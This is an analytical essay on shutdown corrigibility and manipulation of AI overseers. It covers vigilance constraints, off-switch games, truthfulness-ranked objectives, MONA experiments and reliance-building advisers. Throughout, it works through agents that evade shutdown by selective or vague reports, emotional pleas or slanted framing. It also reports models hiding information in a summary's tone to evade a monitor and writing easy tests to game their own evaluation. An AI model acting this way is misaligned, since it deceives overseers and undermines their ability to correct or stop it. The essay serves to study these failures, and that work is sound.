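- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if the instruction is set to "shut down", so $P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than the neutral level on average, so $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

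An agent is called shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures with probability 1 that the overseer is vigilant. Obedience is defined using an intervention because an agent could otherwise count as obedient by making sure that nobody ever requested a shutdown. Caution excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent deletes the only backup, so that stopping it would harm the human by 10 units and letting it continue would harm them by 3. A vigilant overseer would let it continue, although the human would have been better off without the agent.

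Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When the overseer's information implies that continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant overseer requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the shutdown utility. In all other cases the human can expect at least that much. Averaging over everything the overseer might know gives

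$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \;\geq\; 0,$$

where the last step is caution.

These conditions can also serve as constraints in training. Let C be 0 if the overseer is vigilant and 1 if not. Carey and Everitt's algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward R among those that meet all three conditions:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\pi}(C{=}0)=1,\;\; P^{\pi}(S{=}0 \mid do(H{=}0))=1,\;\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0.$$

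If any policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable one. This follows directly from the definition.

### How much the vigilance condition requires

Vigilance depends on what the agent's messages reveal to someone who knows its policy. In an invented example, one job in ten is faulty. For the human, continuing is worth 10 if the job is sound and −20 if it is faulty, and stopping is worth 0. If the agent reports fully on sound jobs and vaguely on faulty ones, a vague report shows that the job is faulty. An overseer who does not infer this and lets the job continue is not vigilant, so the agent's policy violates the constraint.

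But suppose the agent sends the same vague report about every job. Given what the overseer knows, continuing a job is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, so an overseer who lets every job continue counts as vigilant. With full reports, the overseer would stop the faulty jobs, and the average value per job would be 9. If the agent earns 10 for each job it continues, it averages 10 per job with vague reports and 9 with full ones. Both policies meet the constraints, so the algorithm picks the one with vague reports.

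Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This claim is true of an agent that is vague only about its faults, but not of one that is vague about everything. They note that an overseer can be vigilant with any amount of information, for example by always requesting shutdown, and that better information about the agent's plans allows vigilance with fewer requests. To get informative reports, a designer would have to add a reward for completeness or a penalty for shutdowns that a better report would have made unnecessary. In the vague-reports example, only the reward would help, because there are no shutdowns to penalise.

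Requiring probability 1 is also very strict. In the running example, suppose that sound jobs always get a full report. A vigilant overseer would then infer a fault from any of the four messages about the faulty job and stop the agent. The real overseer lets it continue with probability 0.8 after a selective report and 0.1 even after a full one, so no message satisfies the constraint and the algorithm returns nothing. If the designer lowers the required probability to 0.9, only the full report qualifies.

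Carey and Everitt defend the strict version by considering changes in the human's wishes, and in the resulting instructions, that don't make the human less vigilant. They show that an agent leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would under *all* such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If there is any chance of a lapse in vigilance, the human would have been better off shutting the agent down under some possible set of wishes. Even so, they expect some existing methods to fall short of ensuring vigilance with probability 1, and they leave open how close to 1 is safe enough.

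### Manipulation that the constraint allows

The constraint specifies what the overseer must do but not how the agent gets the overseer to do it. In the running example, an agent could exaggerate the fault until every overseer stopped the job. Exaggerating would meet the strict constraint, but an honest, full report would not. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent might manipulate a human into being vigilant, as long as its other actions make up for the harm.

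An agent could also influence the human's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might not request shutdown, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. Their definition concerns behaviour and its results, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't *attempt* to manipulate anyone. A tester can apply the behavioural definition without access to the agent's internals, but the result applies only to a particular overseer. The same reports might ensure vigilance in an engineer with a free afternoon but not in one who has to approve fifty jobs before lunch.

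The greatest practical difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for an overseer. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when the designer gets the utility function wrong, so an algorithm that needs the correct one as an input doesn't solve that problem.

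They suggest several ways to approximate vigilance without using its formal definition as a training objective. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies. They also suggest training an agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail, and using indifference methods to remove its motive to lie. Together, these last two methods would reward the agent for a complete answer, but not for any effect the answer has through the human's decision. The formal definition then serves as a standard for testing such a design.

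### An agent that shares the human's goal

An agent that did have the human's utility function would have a reason to inform the human, since better decisions would benefit both. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2025) studies such an agent, which can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for the human to approve or reject the action. Earlier work showed that an agent with the human's goal never loses by waiting if the human is rational and knows everything the agent knows. In the 2025 game, the agent and the human can each have private information.

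In their example, an agent writes code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff both receive if the code runs, and they receive 0 if it doesn't.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
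| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the human's best policy is to reject the code on version 1.0 and approve it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better together if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Garber and colleagues prove that this policy, which averages 1.75, is optimal. Under it, the agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares exactly.

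If the agent could say which type of code it had written, the human would have full information and would approve only the combinations worth 3 and 5, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, leaving all decisions to the human is optimal. But if the agent can communicate only part of it, the agent may defer to the human less often than it would with no communication. A shared goal therefore motivates the agent to inform the human but not always to defer, and the designer still has to specify that goal.

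### Ranking truthfulness above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts this game and tries to avoid needing the human's full utility function. The design develops the idea of rewarding the content of a report by giving truthfulness its own term, which takes priority over the task.

| Rank | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down |
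| 2 | Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if a list of other goals is unaffected, otherwise negative |
| 5 | Task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$. The weights fall from the first term to the last, with gaps large enough that a gain on the task can't make up for breaking a higher-ranked rule. For truthfulness, the required gap is

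$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

A false sentence changes the truthfulness term from +1 to −1, which subtracts $2\alpha_3$ from the agent's objective. It can add at most $\alpha_4$ through the impact term and $2B\alpha_5$ through the task. For example, if $B = 10$, $\alpha_3 = 42$, $\alpha_4 = 41$ and $\alpha_5 = 1$, a lie subtracts 84 and adds at most 61.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps for the other terms are also suitable, then in a single round an agent following any optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working and says only true things. The agent also keeps its impact as low as possible and pursues the task within those limits. This holds even if the human is not fully rational.

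Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that the human also benefits. The proof assumes that the overseer is vigilant and that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. The design therefore relies on the overseer's vigilance but gives the agent no reason to bring it about.

### What counts as truthful

In Nayebi's model, the agent speaks a simple formal language. Each sentence is true in a certain set of situations, where a situation consists of the state of the world and what the agent has observed. The truthfulness term is +1 if and only if every sentence in the message is true in the actual situation.

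Under this definition, a selective report and an empty message are as truthful as a full report, since neither contains a false sentence. If every sentence in the plea is true, all four messages in the running example earn +1. The deference term is also the same for all four, because the agent waits for the overseer's decision in each case. If the impact term is the same too, and the task term is 10 for continuing and 0 for stopping, the selective report scores highest, with an expected value of 8.

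Nayebi responds to part of this problem in a 2026 version of the paper, where the impact term is meant to block true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. Whether it does so depends on the goals in its list. One suggested goal concerns whether someone can switch the agent off. The formula measures whether someone *could* press the switch, and none of the four messages changes that. However, Nayebi's explanation describes a penalty for any change in the probability that somebody presses it. On that reading, the term penalises the full report more than the selective one, as the impact measures discussed earlier do.

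The designer could add an intact database to the list of goals. Suppose continuing the faulty job would corrupt the database, which would stay intact if the agent did nothing. The expected damage is then 0.1 after a full report, 0.5 after silence and 0.8 after a selective report. This goal favours the full report, but the designer has to think of the relevant harm in advance, and the agent now gains from making a shutdown more likely. It could do that by reporting only what went wrong, and every sentence in that report might be true.

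### When the terms are learned

Nayebi also considers an agent that has only learned estimates of the five terms. For a single round, the probability that the agent breaks a safety rule is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned score. C is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. The abstract describes the error in each term as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the *largest* error in the total score over all possible histories. If the learned grader mistakes a single false sentence for a true one and everything else is exact, this error is $2\alpha_3$. The margin for truthfulness is always less than $2\alpha_3$, so the bound is then above 4 whatever the weights are, which is uninformative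 because a probability can't exceed 1.

The version for many rounds discounts each later round by a factor γ, and also requires each safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the four safety weights and $B\alpha_5$. The margin for the impact term is less than $\alpha_4$, the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than a quarter of their sum. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so that the agent gives each round less than a ninth of the weight of the one before. This discount is too steep for an agent that spends a night rewriting a database, which has to plan much further ahead.

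In 2025, Nayebi called the framework implementable and proposed estimating truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved sources, with tests like TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether language models repeat common human falsehoods. Such tests don't show whether an agent has left a fault out of a report on its own work, and retrieved sources wouldn't mention the fault. Nayebi noted that these tests work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and that agents working for hours with tools would need richer data. In the 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

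A designer could keep Nayebi's ranking but change the truthfulness term, so that a report earns +1 only if it is true and includes every recorded fact that would change the overseer's decision. The selective report would then earn −1, and nothing the agent gained by continuing could make up for that. The grader would need to predict how the overseer would decide with more information, but it wouldn't need the overseer's utility function. The rule's weakness is that it would also require the agent to report facts that change the decision for reasons unrelated to whether the job should continue. For example, if the overseer would feel guilty enough about discarding a night's work to change the decision, the agent would have to mention how many hours it had spent.

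## Whether speech can be split into permitted and forbidden paths

The number of hours an agent has spent on a job is a fact about the job, but hearing it can also make an overseer feel guilty about stopping the job. The earlier objective that rewarded effects through belief and ignored effects through sympathy assumed that each message affects only belief or only sympathy, which is rarely true of ordinary language. If a designer can't separate the part of a message that informs from the part that sways, the objective can't reward one and ignore the other.

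### One message, several effects

Suppose the agent writes that the rebuild failed and that 40,000 customer records may be gone by morning. This single action tells the overseer about the fault, presents it as a loss of records rather than a delay, and will probably frighten anyone responsible for those records.

A designer can separate an agent's work from its report by having another system send the overseer a default message. But a designer can't separate the information in a sentence from its framing, because information always comes in some wording and order. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents steer one another, defines persuasion as providing "information, arguments, or framings" that the target takes into its reasoning. This definition puts informing and framing in the same category.

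The designer also has to decide which nodes to draw in the causal influence diagram. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate cleanly, though the diagram would treat them as separate nodes. An AI system's own representation of the world may not separate them at all.

### Belief as a recanting witness

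Suppose the designer draws the nodes anyway. The message affects whether the overseer believes the fault is serious, and this belief affects the decision both directly and by causing fear. The designer wants to keep the direct route and cut the one through fear. Belief is then a recanting witness, because it has to take its new value on the direct route and its default value on the route through fear. As a result, experiments can't measure the two effects separately.

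An invented version of the fault example shows this. Overseers are frightened exactly when they believe the fault is serious, and they stop the agent only if they both believe this and are frightened. 90% of overseers believe it after a full report, and 50% believe it even if the agent stays silent. The chance that the agent continues is therefore 0.1 after a report and 0.5 after silence, as before.

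To score the full report, the designer combines what an overseer believes after the report with what they would have feared after silence. The overseer then stops the agent only if they would believe the fault is serious in both cases. Experiments reveal the 90% and the 50% but not their overlap, which could be anything from 40% to 50%, so the score could be anything from 5 to 6.

The two models of the overseer's random draw from 1 to 10 give the two ends of this range. If the overseer continues after a full report only on a draw of 1, every draw that would make them stop the agent after silence would also make them stop it after the report, and the score is 5. If they continue only on a draw of 10, they would stop the agent in both cases only on draws from 6 to 9, and the score is 6. Even an experiment that could calm or frighten overseers directly wouldn't settle which score is right, because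 the score depends on what the same person would believe after each of two different messages.

The calculation would be questionable even if the designer knew the overlap. Someone who learns that customer records are about to disappear has good reason to be alarmed, and the alarm may be why they act. The objective is instead calculated for a hypothetical person who believes there is a serious fault but may be as calm as if they had heard nothing. In the example, a calm overseer never stops the agent, so excluding the path through fear also removes much of the effect of the information.

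The original path-specific objective avoids the recanting witness by cutting the arrow from the agent's message to the overseer's belief, but this cut also removes the agent's reward for informing the overseer.

### Choosing among true facts

Allowing any true message may not let a designer avoid psychology altogether, because an agent could still mislead its overseers by choosing which facts to report. Suppose the agent knows 20 facts about a job and has room for five. It can then write 15,504 different reports, ignoring order. If four of the 20 facts concern the fault, 4,368 of these reports leave it out completely, so an agent that picked facts at random would omit the fault 28% of the time. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could omit it every time.

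Requiring all 20 facts would prevent omission, but the agent could still choose their order and wording. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how much such choices can slant a summary. In each of 160 scenarios, a language model received six facts, three for a decision and three against, and wrote two short summaries for the person deciding. One followed a neutral instruction, and the other followed an instruction that mentioned an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment. Neither instruction told the model to mislead anyone. The table shows how much the goal changed the summaries across 12 model configurations.

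| What the experiment compared | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse ones | −0.004 | 0.031 |
| Space given to favourable facts rather than adverse ones | −0.028 | 0.146 |
| How often a favourable fact came before an adverse one | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| Share of the original numbers left out | −0.005 | 0.039 |
| Wording that favoured the goal | 0.146 | 0.305 |

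Leaving out one adverse fact would change the first measure by 0.333, so even the largest change amounts to less than a tenth of a fact per summary. The models kept the facts but changed their order and especially their wording. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" reports the number correctly but makes it sound small. A grader that checked only for missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong.

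Nobody in the experiment made a decision after reading the summaries, so we can't tell from it how much these changes would influence an overseer. But it does show that neither truth nor completeness determines how a model presents the facts.

### Six lines and four messages

Researchers have proposed several other ways to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. We can test them on the full report, the selective report, the plea and a frightening but accurate warning. The warning contains the same facts as the full report but opens with the worst possible outcome and urges the overseer to act before it is too late.

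| Proposed line | Full report | Selective report | Plea | Frightening warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence is true | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The influence is not covert | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| The influence does not bypass reason | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden | Unclear |
| The agent does not intend to deceive | Allowed | Depends on the motive | Allowed | Allowed |
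| The decision still follows the overseer's values | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | A matter of degree |
| The overseer observes the agent's conduct accurately | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

**Covertness.** *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. That definition covers the selective report, since the overseer doesn't know anything is missing. The plea is harder to classify, because it hides the fault but asks for sympathy openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire, and an open appeal to guilt may be one case where it does.

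Covertness is also difficult to measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people may be wrong about how a system is influencing them, and that asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures manipulation's effect by the change in a person's beliefs. In the shutdown case, this measure couldn't distinguish manipulation from information, because an honest report of a fault should also change the overseer's beliefs a great deal.

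**Bypassing reason.** *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under their scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. The plea fails this test because the agent's appeal for sympathy is not evidence about the database. The warning is harder to classify because it might help one overseer concentrate and make another panic. Every fact in the selective report would hold up under scrutiny, and the overseer may reason well from those facts and still reach a false conclusion. We could forbid the report as dishonest or opaque, but then we would have to decide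 how much an honest agent must disclose.

Some alignment researchers doubt that anyone can define covertness objectively, since almost anything can appeal to someone's biases or emotions. One suggested replacement uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside of a system and its surroundings must pass. A cell's membrane has channels that let some substances in, whereas a needle bypasses those channels by piercing the membrane. A person's boundary would consist of their senses and the way they interpret what they perceive, and manipulation would be influence that gets inside without passing through this boundary properly.

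All information changes the brain of the person who receives it, and our four messages all reach the overseer as text on a screen. If the boundary is the eye, all four pass through it properly. If the boundary also includes the overseer's judgement, we need to know which messages bypass that judgement, and the blanket was supposed to be our way of finding that out.

In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed defining deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. True statements can meet this definition, so the selective report is deceptive if the agent sends it to avoid shutdown, but not if the agent sends it only because copying successes from a log takes less work. The plea and the warning need not cause any false belief, so covering them requires a wider theory of manipulation.

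Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine four elements of such a theory: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it is harmful. Under the ordinary objective, the selective report has all four. But incentive and intent alone do not make a report manipulative. The agent that earns 12 for being shut down, and therefore reports its fault in full, has an incentive to influence the overseer and intends to do so, yet the overseer receives exactly the report they asked for. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also stress that intent is hard to establish without access to the agent's utility function and model of the world, which are often only implicit in a language model.

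**Acting freely.** Another approach is to check whether the overseer's decision still depends on what the overseer values. One formal version compares how well the outcome suits people who act on their own values with how well it would suit them if they acted on someone else's. When the outcome depends only on the decision, this gives

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[v(D_v)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[v(D_{v'})\big],$$

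where $D_v$ is the decision of an overseer with values v, and v and v′ are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Suppose overseers are either cautious, and want to stop a job with this fault, or tolerant of the risk, and want it to continue. The formula weights both types equally, and counts getting the preferred outcome as 1 and getting the other as −1. Power is then the chance that a cautious overseer stops the agent minus the chance that a tolerant one does.

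| Message | Cautious overseers who stop | Tolerant overseers who stop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Selective report | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Plea | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Frightening warning | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |

These numbers are invented, but they fit the running example if nine in ten real overseers are cautious. They also show how the warning goes wrong, by making most tolerant overseers act against their own judgement of the risk. But to calculate power, the designer has to predict how the overseer would decide if they had different values.

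The formula also doesn't account for an agent that changes the overseer's values. Its inventor added a penalty for moving those values away from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing, but this would also discourage the agent from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who might learn from it. The inventor later withdrew the measure. The formula defines power as a difference, so an agent can increase it by lowering the term being subtracted, and an agent that maximised power could have a reason to make the world terrible by most people's standards.

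*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) uses causal diagrams to distinguish trust from capture. Overseers may intervene less because they have seen an agent's conduct accurately and come to trust it, or because the agent has captured their veto by degrading their information, options or coordination.

Clark's diagram runs from the agent's policy to its conduct, then to the overseer's observation of that conduct, the decision and the outcome. It may also contain an arrow directly from the policy to the observation, which represents influence that doesn't depend on what the agent did. The usual graphical test can't distinguish trust from capture, because good conduct and a misleading report both affect the decision through the observation. Clark's test is to keep the observation truthful and check whether the agent's best policy becomes less valuable.

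In the running example, the ordinary agent's best score falls from 8 to 1 when the overseer is certain to learn of the fault, so the agent has a 7-point incentive for capture. The warning passes the test as legitimate because its facts are accurate. A plea attached to a full report would also pass, because the diagram has no arrow for sympathy.

The test gives a strange result for the path-specific agent that sends a selective report because doing so takes less work. The agent passes because its score is 4.75 whether or not the overseer learns the truth, even though its report has misled the overseer. Clark also admits that if overseers can no longer evaluate an agent's conduct, the distinction classifies every fall in their willingness to intervene as capture. The test is therefore least useful for the most capable agents.

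None of these lines lets a designer sort the four messages correctly from their text alone. The designer also needs to know something about the overseer's mind, the agent's motives or what really happened in the job.

### Removing the stake instead of sorting the messages

A defender of path-specific objectives can accept all of this and reply that the designer doesn't need to sort messages. Under the ordinary objective, training favours whichever of the 15,504 reports is most likely to keep the agent running. That report might influence the overseer through what it omits, its order, its wording or some technique nobody has named. If the agent's score doesn't depend on the decision, training doesn't select messages for their effect on the overseer.

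This answers the complaint by Soares and colleagues that penalizing deception leads agents to look for whatever the definition of deception leaves out. An agent without a stake has no reason to look for such loopholes. The recanting witness problem also disappears, because the designer treats the overseer's whole mind as one unit instead of separating their beliefs from their fears.

A familiar comparison is a surveyor who inspects a house for a fixed fee. The surveyor must still choose which defects to mention first and how to describe them, and the report may frighten the buyer. But the surveyor earns the same whether or not the sale goes ahead, so we can prefer this surveyor to one who works on commission without working out when it is legitimate to frighten a buyer.

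*JANUS* offers some support for this reply. The facts, their order in the prompt and the request were the same in both conditions, but stating a goal changed how the models presented the facts. However, the neutral summaries served as the baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that they were balanced. Giannouris and colleagues gave the models goals in a prompt, whereas a path-specific objective would have to remove a motive that training creates.

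### What the reply assumes

The reply requires a complete cut. Suppose a fraction λ of the agent's score still comes from the overseer's real decision, perhaps because overseers who stop a job also give the agent a lower rating. Each message then scores

$$(1-\lambda)\times 5+\lambda\times(\text{its ordinary score}),$$

which puts the selective report 7λ ahead of the full one. If nothing else distinguishes the two, the agent prefers the selective report however small λ is. With a payment of 1 for a complete answer, the agent sends the full report as long as λ is below 1/7. But if it could find a message that always persuaded the overseer to let it continue, the limit would fall to 1/9. A strong reward for informing can therefore make up for a small leak, though it has less room to do so as the agent gets better at persuasion.

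A motive to manipulate may come from decisions other than shutdown. An overseer also decides how closely to watch an agent, how much computing power to give it and whether to believe its next report. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may still gain from an overseer who sees it as an ally. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for instance by preventing a system from affecting people, from hiding it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on them. A path-specific objective only hides the incentive. Influencing people still benefits the agent in the real world, so a later round of training on real outcomes could bring the motive back.

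The objective also does not erase what a model learned earlier. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to pick up both persuasive and manipulative ways of writing. A model can repeat these habits even if it gains nothing from them. They therefore argue that anyone assessing a system's incentives should look at the whole training setup, not just the objective.

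The overseer's decision must also be stable enough that messages not selected for their influence rarely do harm. This isn't guaranteed, since 28% of the random reports omit the fault. Stability may be more likely if overseers know what a complete report contains and can ask for whatever is missing.

Finally, the agent needs a separate reason to inform the overseer, and supplying one partly brings back the difficulty of separating permitted from forbidden speech. Checking a report against the job's records is easier than judging whether a sentence works through reason or through fear, but a grader may also reward certain styles. If it gives higher marks to confident prose, training will favour confident prose, which overseers may find reassuring. Training could therefore still push the agent towards wording that sways overseers, even though the designer has removed its stake in their decision.

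The reply therefore shows that a designer doesn't have to divide each sentence into permitted and forbidden parts. Whether the resulting messages are harmless still depends on the overseer, the grader and the model's earlier training.

### Fixed answers and free text

Requiring free text to be true is too weak a test because many different reports can be true. The test would be enough if only one report were true. Suppose the agent fills in a form that asks whether the job finished, whether it lost data and whether a backup exists, each with a yes-or-no answer. The form also asks for one of four levels of damage, which the designer defines by the number of records affected. Of the 32 ways to complete the form, only one matches the job's records. To sway the overseer through the form, the agent would have to give a false answer, which a grader with the records could detect.

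The form would also remove most of the freedom that the models in *JANUS* used, because every agent would have to answer the same questions in the same order, without adjectives. Giannouris and colleagues didn't test forms, so this is an inference from where the changes occurred in free text.

A designer could show each of the 32 possible forms to 100 overseers and measure how often they stop the agent. These trials would help the designer choose a baseline and look for answers that overseers tend to misunderstand. Nobody could run such trials for every paragraph an agent might write. Even with forms, the trials wouldn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of fear, because a form that reports lost data may also frighten the overseer. But every honest agent would send the same form about the same job, so an honest agent can't choose how frightening to make it.

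The drawback of this restriction is that the designer has to know in advance what to ask. If the agent has copied customer records to a public server, all four answers may still be correct and reassuring. Free text lets the agent mention a problem that nobody foresaw, which is one of the main reasons to ask it for a report.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 70 out of 100 faulty jobs have a fault that the form covers. Overseers stop 90% of these, as they would after a full report. In the other 30 cases, the form contains only good news, so overseers stop 20%, as they would after a selective report. In total they stop 63 + 6 = 69 jobs. With free text, they stop 90 if the agent always reports fully and 20 if it always reports selectively. The form is therefore better if the agent would otherwise report selectively more than 30% of the time. If the form covered 90 of the 100 faults, this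 threshold would fall to 10%.

A form is most useful when the designer has little confidence that the agent's stake is gone, and free text becomes more attractive as that confidence grows. If the agent shares the human's goals, a narrow channel may also make it defer to the human less often, as in the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues.

One compromise is to add a box for anything the questions don't cover. The agent could then report the public server, but it could also choose again which facts to include and how to word them. A second system could rewrite the text in plain language and shuffle the points before the overseer sees them. This would limit the effect of the agent's phrasing but not of its omissions, and the designer would have to ensure that the second system had no stake in the decision either. The overseer could also treat anything in the box as a reason to check the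 records, so that the decision to continue never rests on the agent's free text alone.

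## Applying the method to language models and testing the result

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to produce whatever text preceded a high reward. The designer has no causal diagram from which to delete an arrow. To cut the path through the overseer's decision, the designer must instead ensure that training never makes a message more or less likely because of what the overseer decided after reading it.

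### Keeping the decision out of training

The overseer's decision can affect the agent's reward without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains the database agent on whole jobs. The agent works for a while, reports to the overseer and, if the overseer lets it continue, does more work and earns more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits later rewards to everything the agent wrote before them, including the report. A report that keeps the agent running therefore gets credit for the rest of the night's work, even if the reward function has no term for shutdown.

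To prevent this, the developer can score the parts of the job separately. The developer rewards the report only for being complete, not for anything that happens later. Work before the report can earn reward for later results, but the developer computes those results by running a saved copy of the job twice, once with the instruction set to "continue" and once with it set to "shut down". An option that takes less computation is to stop counting rewards at the report and have a grader estimate how useful the work so far will be. Work after the decision earns reward as usual, because the agent can no longer influence that decision.

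Selecting the training data can let the overseers' decision influence the agent's training again. Suppose a developer trains the agent to imitate transcripts of completed jobs. On faulty jobs, the agent sends full and selective reports equally often, and overseers let it continue after 10% of the full reports and 80% of the selective ones. About 89% of the faulty jobs that reach completion then contain a selective report, so the agent learns to write selective reports even though nobody has rewarded it for one. Keeping whichever version of a model completes the most jobs also favors selective reports.

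The developer must also choose what the grader sees.

| What the grader sees | Path through the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Cut | The grader can't tell which facts are missing |
| The report and the job's records | Cut | The grader misses problems that the records don't show |
| The report and the overseer's real decision | Open | The grader may treat permission to continue as a sign of a good report |
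| The report and a simulated overseer's decision | Open, through the simulation | The agent may learn to persuade the simulated overseer |

### Experiments that removed later rewards

One experiment in *MONA* closely parallels the simulated overseer. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then read only the rewritten text and accepted or rejected the applicant. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

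Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, the model described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. The monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

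The researchers then trained the model with the same rewards but gave the first step no credit for the second step's reward. The model's decisions no longer depended on nationality, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality. This is evidence that withholding credit for later rewards can stop a model from slanting a summary, even when the monitor can't detect the slant.

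The slant returned when the researchers rewarded the summary according to the loan decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model quickly learned to steer the copy's decision through the summary's tone. A developer who rewards reports according to a simulated overseer's decisions should expect the same problem.

Asking someone to predict the outcome can also restore the path. *MONA* gives the example of an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the slanted summary without knowing why. For the same reason, a grader should judge whether a report would help the overseer decide well, rather than predict whether the overseer will let the agent continue.

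In a second experiment, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them, so it could influence its own evaluation. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it wrote tests so simple that poor code could pass. When the test-writing step got no credit for how the code later performed, the model earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on tests it had never seen.

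Both experiments had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The method also can't prevent manipulation that benefits the agent within a single step, such as misleading the person who approves the report.

### Approval over a long relationship

An agent with no stake in shutdown might still gain from an overseer who relies on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages to a person. The person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have done anyway. In each round, the adviser sends either its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. After a message that builds reliance,

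$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where η is the strength of the message and δ is the rate at which reliance fades.

Building reliance lowers the adviser's approval in the current round by c. But people who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so each unit of ε adds α to its approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at γ times the one before, building reliance can pay only if

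$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

In Oberman's numerical example, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, α is 1 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.909. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the person starts with no reliance. Building reliance in the first round of a 15-round session causes an immediate loss of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each of the other 14 rounds, a gain of 0.097 after discounting. In a 16-round session, the discounted gain is 0.102. The adviser's best policy is therefore to build reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

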